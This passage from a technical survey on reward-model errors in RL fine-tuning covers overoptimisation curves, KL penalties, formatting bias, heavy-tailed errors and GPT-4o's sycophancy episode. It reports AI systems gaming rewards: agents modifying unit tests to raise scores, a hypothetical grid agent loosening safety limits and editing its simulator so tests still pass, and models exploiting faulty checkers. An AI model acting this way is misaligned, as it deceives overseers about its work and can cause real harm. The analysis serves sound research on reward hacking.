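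*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective* (Razin et al., 2025) tests how a reward model's accuracy and variance affect policy gradient training. The experiment fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. Five proxy reward models were trained in the usual way and had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own outputs. A sixth was made from ArmoRM by narrowing the gaps between its scores without changing their order, so it ranked outputs exactly as ArmoRM did. After rescaling to a common range, the sixth had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. It raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary proxies raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM directly.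 With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a proxy's variance and 0.94 with the average of its variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the relationship may be weaker among ordinary reward models. High variance also doesn't ensure a matching gain in true reward if the proxy is inaccurate. In a second experiment, this happened with a small, inaccurate model called RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward.

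Starting variance also does not predict the stall on a mediocre output. In the five-output example, the starting variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the proxy that underrates the mediocre output, yet training is thousands of times faster under the proxy. Under the true reward, the variance drops sharply once the policy has concentrated.

### Accuracy weighted by harm

If errors on low-scoring outputs are mostly harmless, a measure of accuracy should ignore them. Shang and colleagues define a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected reply scores below the policy's average proxy reward before training. They used 13 public reward models to train four language models with RLOO, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the rank correlation, calculated from their published results, between each measure of accuracy and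 the gain in true reward.

| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Only the two Llama models show a clear improvement, and a rank correlation across 13 reward models has a standard error of about 0.3. The two measures are almost identical for Qwen, probably because a base model's own replies score so low that hardly any rejected reply falls below their average. Giving more weight to likely replies did not help consistently. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts. The benchmark's paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), likewise concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and that accuracy predicts results better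 for best-of-N sampling, where the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter.

The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 83% of the training pairs correctly and produced the largest gain in true reward of all 13 reward models for OLMo, 0.28. For Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the true reward by 1.95, while each of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama's replies to the original model's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy was 85% for both policies, so it didn't predict this difference. The reward model's worst errors were probably on replies that only the Llama policy began to write during training, and a fixed set of pairs can't measure those errors.

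### When similar outputs share parameters

Suppose that in the five-output example, the best output has a feature vector of length 1.5 and the mediocre output has one of length 1. The pushes on their logits under the true reward then depend heavily on the angle between the two vectors. The table uses the three angles that Shang and colleagues simulated.

| Angle between the vectors | Push on best | Push on mediocre |
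|---|---|---|
| 135° (opposed) | −0.31 | +0.35 |
| 90° (unrelated) | +0.11 | +0.40 |
| 45° (similar) | +0.54 | +0.45 |

When the vectors of the mediocre and best outputs are opposed, rewarding the mediocre output makes the best one less likely, and for some starting policies the expected true reward never exceeds the mediocre level. When the vectors are similar, rewarding the mediocre output makes the best one more likely too, and the policy doesn't stall. Underrating the mediocre output is then harmful. If the vectors are similar enough, the penalty also makes the best output less likely, and the policy never gets close to the optimum. Nobody knows in advance how similar two replies are to a language model, so it is hard to tell which partly correct answers to leave unrewarded.

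Sharing also means that a model can learn one habit that exploits an error on every prompt. Egashira and colleagues made their arithmetic checker accept any reply containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their replies with it and mostly still reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they began writing code and inventing its output. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers.

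To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they measured its initial frequency and its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the replies containing it. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually made accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out, roughly as we would expect from the theorem on unlikely outputs. Rare phrases with a positive one could still spread, because some correct answers contained them and training on those answers made the phrases more common. A low starting probability therefore protects less against an error in a real network than with separate logits.

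The rate of reward errors was a poor predictor of how much they harmed training. When the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, it was soon accepting nearly every reply, and learning stalled because the reward barely varied. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer halved the range of wrong answers accepted but made the results worse, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

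Chance can also affect whether a policy finds a reward error. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty replies that the judge accepted.

Naturally occurring errors don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using the original tests for one group, about three per task, and about a hundred extra tests per task instead for the other. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and at least 47% of the programs counted as falsely accepted were actually wrong. But the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the share of falsely accepted programs did not grow over 400 steps. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training probably had no common pattern to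 reinforce. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might still develop one.

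## How true reward rises and then falls during training

A reward error can be harmless for hundreds of updates and still lower the true reward in a longer run. Early in training, a policy gives many bad answers that the proxy and the true reward both score low, so removing them raises both. Later it chooses among answers that all score well, and reward errors determine more of those choices. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. Training past that turning point is called overoptimisation.

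### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

Finding the point where true reward starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. Gao and colleagues instead used the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the small models. Because the gold model could score any reply cheaply, they could track the true reward alongside the proxy reward from the small model.

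The gold score rose and then fell, and the curve fitted the formula

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and α and β are fitted constants. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in these runs. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the height of the peak is β times this value of d. The score returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

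True reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. The value of α was about the same for every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If α is 1, for example, a β of 0.5 puts the peak at d = 2.7 with a height of 1.4, and a β of 0.4 puts it at d = 4.5 with a height of 1.8.

Gao and colleagues found the formula for reinforcement learning by trying several. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't hold for the first few updates. They tested their formula for best-of-N sampling, d(α − βd), more strictly. They chose it using data with N up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000 before running that experiment. The distance d is not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N did, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

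"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports separate runs with a KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much like that of early stopping, because it made the run settle at a shorter distance. We would expect this if the extra proxy score consisted of reward error. The paper warns that the result may depend on its training settings.

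Fresh labels should help more. Suppose a run covers its distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model and the same α and β. Adding up the stages gives

R(d) = d (α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. This is a calculation under generous assumptions, and it must fail for large k, since it promises unlimited reward.

### How much preference data allows

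Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one in terms of the number of comparisons, M, and the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference, K. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

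Both limits come from treating training as a choice among replies whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Picking the best of n replies gains about σ√(2 ln n) and produces a KL divergence of about ln n, so a policy limited to a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The other limit depends on the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about any others. If a fraction p of those replies is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than the best of about 2pM replies, a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With p at 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and three million allow at most 4.7.

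To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed policy and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten versions of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N.

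For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained at least 97% for every proxy with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise flipped a third of the labels. A line in log M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish between these two formulas. M was also increased by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the effect of more labels can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts.

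The law implies that the KL budget should grow as log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies moving the policy only 2.3 nats further. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and a tenfold error in p also shifts the budget by 2.3 nats. Developers can therefore use the law to decide how fast the budget should grow, but they still have to find its starting value by measurement.

The theory explains the plateau in true reward better than the fall that follows. In the theory, an ideal proxy gives each reply its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing harder for such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The fall must therefore come from the ways real reward models differ from that ideal. The experiments used only best-of-N and an exact reweighting of sampled replies by e^(R/β), so they don't show whether a policy gradient run follows the same law.

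### The same curve without a reward model

Overoptimisation can also occur in DPO, which uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO inverts the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant, so DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They repeated each run at seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through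 the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest hardly did when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did, so these data aren't evidence for the logarithm in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to too few constraints, since each comparison constrains only the difference between the implied rewards of two replies. A model can widen that difference while both replies lose probability, and the lost probability then goes to replies that nobody has compared. In their runs, the preferred replies lost probability as training went on, and the win rate rose and then fell.

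### Why the true reward turns

The fitted curves describe how true reward rises and then falls, but they do not explain why. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the expected value of any reward is a linear function of these coordinates. For a single choice among three outputs, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same output.

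Suppose the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The proxy reward is correct for C but wrongly ranks A above B. Training starts with equal probabilities and moves them in the direction that increases expected proxy reward fastest. Each output's probability then changes in proportion to its proxy reward minus the average of the three, which is +0.4 for A, +0.2 for B and −0.6 for C.

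| Point on the route | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| C reaches zero | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At first, the policy shifts probability away from C, and both the proxy and true rewards rise. Once C's probability reaches zero, the policy is on an edge of the triangle and can only shift probability from B to A, which raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The true reward therefore falls while the policy collapses from two good outputs to one.

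Whether the true reward falls depends on the angle between the true and proxy rewards, measured after subtracting each reward's average. In the example, this angle is 34 degrees. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope, the true reward must rise at first. Each later bend turns the route further from the direction of the proxy, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues. In a polytope with many faces, the route has many small bends.

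Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the fall is by generating small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they blended the rewards and can't be applied to language models. The falls were less common when the proxy was close to the true reward.

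### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. A policy change at an angle φ from the proxy can lower such a true reward only if φ exceeds 90° − θ. The designer can check this from the proxy alone, because the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved is proportional to cos φ. The rule is to stop when that gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector.

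In the example, the proxy reward rises by 0.75 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.14 on the second. When θ is 34 degrees, the threshold is 0.42, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is highest. If the designer could guarantee an angle below 11 degrees, training would continue to A, because a true reward that close to the proxy could not be higher at B than at A.

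In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it protects against the worst true reward within the angle, while most of the others would have kept rising. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer's bound on the angle is too small.

The angle between two rewards is very hard to use for language models because it counts every possible output equally, and almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense that the policy will never write. Two rewards could have a small angle because they agree about all the nonsense, even if they disagree about most sensible replies.

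### Telling reward hacking from other declines

Developers who can't calculate the turning point have to watch for it, but a falling quality score alone doesn't mean that the policy is exploiting the reward. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) sorts the changes between successive checkpoints by whether the proxy score and an outside judge's score rise or fall. The study used policies about the size of GPT-2, an early, small language model, with a Claude model as the main judge and an OpenAI model as the second. The last column shows how often each kind of change occurred on individual prompts in PPO runs with no KL penalty.

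| Proxy score | Judge's score | Abahana's name | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed | 126 |

Optimisation collapse is different from mode collapse and entropy collapse. It means that training is making the model worse even as measured by the proxy. An unstable learning rate could cause this even with a perfect reward. Evaluator gaming is a separate label for cases where the two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

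The distinctions are useful, but the counts are weak evidence that hacking occurred. When both scores changed, the four combinations came up 26, 37, 27 and 30 times, which is about what we would expect if the changes were unrelated. Each checkpoint writes a new reply, so one lucky or unlucky reply can produce any of the labels. Abahana also reports that the scores before a change predict whether it will count as reward hacking, with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Part of this predictability is probably regression to the mean, because a reply with an unusually low proxy score and an unusually high judge's score tends to be followed by one that looks like hacking.

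Average scores can hide declines on individual prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, the proxy score rose while the judge's score fell on some prompts, but the averages never showed this pattern.

### When greater capability makes an error worse

The worst outcome in the curves so far is a policy that writes poor replies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the same kind of reward error becomes catastrophic in a sufficiently capable agent. The agent in the paper knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the proxy depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent achieved it.

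An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies still. An agent that expertly pursues an unrelated goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. One definition calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes. Incompetence protects against the second outcome, but an agent loses that protection as it becomes more capable.

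Under the main theorem, a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold V. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and v, where v is the value of expertly pursuing an unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of that value. The denominator p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, whereas a dataset of 300,000 comparisons contains at most 300,000 bits.

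Whether the requirement can be met depends on how much information is needed and how much is available. A reward model first trains as a language model on far more than 290 megabytes of text, which also contains information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues' estimate of millions or billions of terabytes assumes that specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes, and that a plan must list a huge number of safe outcomes because any single one will probably be unattainable.

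The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. It further assumes that the true reward is unrelated to what the environment makes possible. A second version relaxes the first assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that this hardly helps, because the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

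Much of the conclusion depends on that step. If each outcome had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, a group of a billion outcomes would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the bound would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about four. Real outcomes lie somewhere between these extremes.

A further theorem, called Goldilocks' law, covers limited capability. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. The law doesn't give a way to find that level for a given proxy. Together, the theorems predict that true reward rises and then falls.

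The limited evidence on capability from language models points the other way. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. However, they tested only two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They thought their curves might not hold for models that can.

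Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The measured results improve until a real blackout happens. The designer could forbid these tricks after seeing them, but would still have to anticipate every other one.

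### Formatting

Developers have documented several rewards that models exploited during fine-tuning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that many preference models reward the look of a reply. They took replies that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and had each preference model choose between the two versions. An unbiased model would choose the version with the feature about half the time. Each figure comes from 200 pairs.

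| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |

Razin et al. and Shang et al. used ArmoRM as the true reward in their experiments, so some of the increase in true reward they measured may come from bold text.

A small amount of data can create such a bias. Adding pairs that favour lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, raised one reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Training a policy with PPO against a reward model biased towards bold text and lists made both more common in its replies, and the increase was larger than with DPO on a fixed set of replies. This is probably because a policy can add a list more easily than it can improve an argument.

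Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. It worked better to train the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one that captures the effect of formatting, and to use only the quality score. This cut the preference for bold from 89% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

People may share some of these preferences. In a set of real conversations rated by users, 7.6% of preferred replies and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold text. The difference may instead arise because better models use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues did not show people the matched pairs that would separate the two explanations.

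### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

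A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a reply pleased the user at that moment. It is usually informative, since a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users also approve of agreement that does them no good. The new signal was therefore a proxy with a systematic error, and giving it more weight increased the reward the model could gain from that error.

Users found the problem after release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company's evaluations had missed it, though some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and positive ratings in tests with real users persuaded the company to release the model. Those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, as the new reward did, so they probably had the same error.

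OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that one default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. This problem is separate from flattery, because even a reward that measured average approval exactly would favour one personality for everyone, just as it favours coffee over tea.

### Special-casing tests

A coding model rewarded for passing tests can earn that reward without solving the task. Suppose the tests check a sorting function on three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one earns the same reward as a program that sorts. An agent that can edit files could more simply change the tests. Marklund and colleagues compare their imagined grid agent to agents reported by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark scores.

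The problem can't be detected from the pass rate, because training raises it directly. Detecting the problem requires new cases that the tests missed, like the counterexamples in the SWE-Gym audit. Storing answers requires different code for each task, so training may not spread it to other tasks, but editing the test file could work on all of them.

### Glossy images

Image models show reward exploitation and mode collapse together. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies text-to-image models trained against HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to human preferences. The trained models produced smooth, glossy, often overexposed pictures in much the same style, whatever the prompt.

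The researchers found the error by comparing the reward model's scores with human judgement. When a prompt asked for a minimalist picture, the image model produced an oily, heavily rendered one, which a person scored low and the reward model scored high. When the researchers added the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image, the reward model's score dropped towards the human one. The reward model scores how closely a picture matches its prompt, using two networks' representations of them, and it evidently overestimates the match for glossy pictures.

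Their remedy changes the reward but not the policy's randomness. They freeze the image model and learn one vector that shifts the reward model's representation of every prompt, then train the image model on the shifted scores. They report better quality and more variety than earlier methods, and human raters agreed. The vector replaces hand-picked words such as "realistic", and the evidence that it works better than such words is experimental.

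Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. It contains 3,200 prompts, each specifying a particular identity, style, layout or tone. A model that has collapsed onto one look fails because its images don't match the prompts. The benchmark therefore detects collapse only when it makes the images wrong, and would miss a model that drew the same composition every time for a vague prompt.

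Chen and colleagues class this collapse as a form of reward hacking. That fits their case, because the bias in the reward determined which style the models converged on, but it doesn't fit the graph-colouring puzzles, where the reward was exact and the model still settled on one of six correct answers.

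## Whether a more random policy withstands reward errors

A theorem links mode collapse to reward errors by showing that maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty gives the same policy as maximising expected reward against an imagined opponent who may lower the reward within certain limits. This suggests that a policy that keeps its randomness can also withstand a faulty reward, provided the errors fall within those limits.

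### A penalty as an opponent

Suppose the opponent sees the policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each reply y. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward. The opponent's changes must satisfy

Σ π₀(y) e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The sum is exactly 1 when the rewards are unchanged, so the opponent can lower the reward of one reply only by raising the reward of others.

To find the most that the opponent can take, let q(y) = π₀(y) e^(Δ(y)/β). Then Δ(y) = β ln(q(y)/π₀(y)), and the values of q add up to at most 1. The policy's expected loss is

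Σ π(y) Δ(y) = β KL(π‖π₀) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/q(y))

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q equals π. The opponent therefore does best by choosing Δ(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which costs the policy β KL(π‖π₀). Writing KL divergence as the largest value of a simpler expression in this way is known as its dual form. It gives

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) = min over allowed Δ of Σ π(y) [r(y) − Δ(y)]

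The left side is the usual penalised objective, so the target distribution is the policy with the highest guaranteed reward.

The opponent cuts most where training has raised a reply's probability most. Suppose the reference makes 1,000 replies equally likely.

| Policy spreads evenly over | Cut on each reply, β = 0.1 | Cut on each reply, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply | 0.69 | 0.0069 |
| 10 replies | 0.46 | 0.0046 |
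| 100 replies | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 replies | 0 | 0 |

If one reply earns 1 and nine others earn 0.9, always giving the best reply earns 1 but guarantees only 0.31 at β = 0.1. Choosing evenly among all ten earns 0.91 and guarantees 0.45. At β = 0.001, the opponent is so weak that always giving the best reply has the better guarantee, 0.99 against 0.91.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved a version of this result for an entropy bonus. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended it to any concave objective. They also proved that the regularised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst reward the opponent can choose. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived the limit and the cut given above for the KL penalty, and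 their counterparts for a wider family of divergences.

The second theorem of Husain and colleagues is weaker than it sounds when the policy makes a single choice. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the opponent's changes give every reply the same reward. In the earlier example with correct answers A and B and wrong answer C, the opponent at β = 1 lowers the rewards of A and B by 0.06 and raises the reward of C by 0.94. All three rewards are then 0.94, so every policy is optimal under the changed rewards.

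A and B also receive the same cut, although A is 2.7 times as likely as B. The cut depends on how much training has changed a reply's probability, so it does not push the policy to even out a preference inherited from the reference.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

If r is the proxy reward and r − Δ is the true reward, then Δ is the reward error. For every error within the limit, the policy's expected true reward is at least the value of its penalised objective. For an error e outside the limit, subtracting a constant brings it inside, which gives a bound for any error:

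expected true reward ≥ expected proxy reward − β KL(π‖π₀) − β ln Σ π₀(y) e^(e(y)/β)

The last term is an allowance for the error. In the earlier example, reply B had a reference probability of one in a million and an error of 1.01. The allowance is 0.0024 at β = 0.1 and 0.996 at β = 0.001. A correct answer is worth only 1, so at β = 0.001 the allowance is nearly as large as that and the guarantee is almost useless.

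As a rough rule, the guarantee covers a reward error on a single reply if the error is smaller than β ln(1/p), where p is the reply's probability under the reference policy. This threshold is the KL penalty for always giving that reply. It is 13.8β for reply B, as found earlier, but only 2.3β for a reply that the reference policy gives a tenth of the time.

An entropy bonus without a reference policy makes the policy robust to a different set of rewards. Eysenbach and Levine consider two outputs with rewards of 2 and 1 and an entropy coefficient of 1. The best policy produces the first output 73% of the time and the second 27%. Their opponent replaces r with r − ln q, where q is any probability distribution over the outputs. Since ln q is never positive, the opponent can only raise rewards. The choice of q that is worst for this policy makes both outputs worth 2.31, more than either was worth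 originally.

Brekelmans and colleagues point out that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is protected only against increases in reward. Subtracting the constant ln 2 turns the bonus into a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The policy stays the same, but the opponent can now lower rewards, and the guaranteed reward falls to 1.62, below the policy's actual expected reward of 1.73.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested whether more random policies withstand reward errors on four standard simulated control tasks. They scored each policy on the worst reward in the set their robustness guarantee covers, and only the policies trained with an entropy bonus did well. That worst reward is r − ln π, and training with the bonus maximises its expected value, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked.

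Their tests on changed environments are more independent. A simulated robot trained without the entropy bonus always pushed a puck along the same route, and it almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers added after training. The robot trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often avoided the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres. In a test that displaced the puck partway through, only the largest bonus protected against large displacements. In all these tests the change came after training, so no policy had been optimised to exploit it.

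In tasks with many steps, the kind of randomness the bonus rewards also matters. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that randomness over actions protects against an opponent with local information, while randomness over the states visited protects against one with global information. An opponent may also use its allowance on reward changes that don't affect the best policy, so *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes removing that harmless part of the reward during training.

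### Errors with heavy tails

The allowance for error is infinite at every β if the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies within any KL budget, however small, can have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward.

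Their construction raises the chance of a reward above a threshold t to c/t by multiplying the probability of every reply above the threshold by the same factor. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. The table uses c = 10 and a reference policy whose chance of a reward above t is 1/t².

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference | Chance after the change | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
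|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | at least 10 | 0.0000002 |

At a threshold of a million, the rare replies contribute 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷), or about 0.00016 nats. All other replies become slightly less probable, which reduces the total to 0.00015. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.000015, while the gain is at least 10.

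If a policy changes only one reply in 100,000, its average true reward barely changes unless the true reward can take extreme values. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the policy is no better than the reference, though not necessarily worse.

By contrast, if the reward errors are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.00015 can gain at most 0.017 standard deviations from them, by the σ√(2K) limit given earlier.

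A policy gradient run might not find the policies in the table, since it reinforces only the replies it draws. It would need about a trillion samples to draw a reply with a reward above a million. Kwa and colleagues also stress that these policies are one family among many with high penalised reward, and that the result depends on how training proceeds. They worry more about runs that hold KL divergence fixed, because the policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, without increasing the KL divergence.

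The corresponding result for light tails is more encouraging. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero. The target distribution weights each reply by e^((V+X)/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the weight on X doesn't affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore gets the same expected true reward as it would from training on V alone with the same β, although it moves further from the reference. This argument holds only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, since otherwise the target distribution doesn't exist when β is small.

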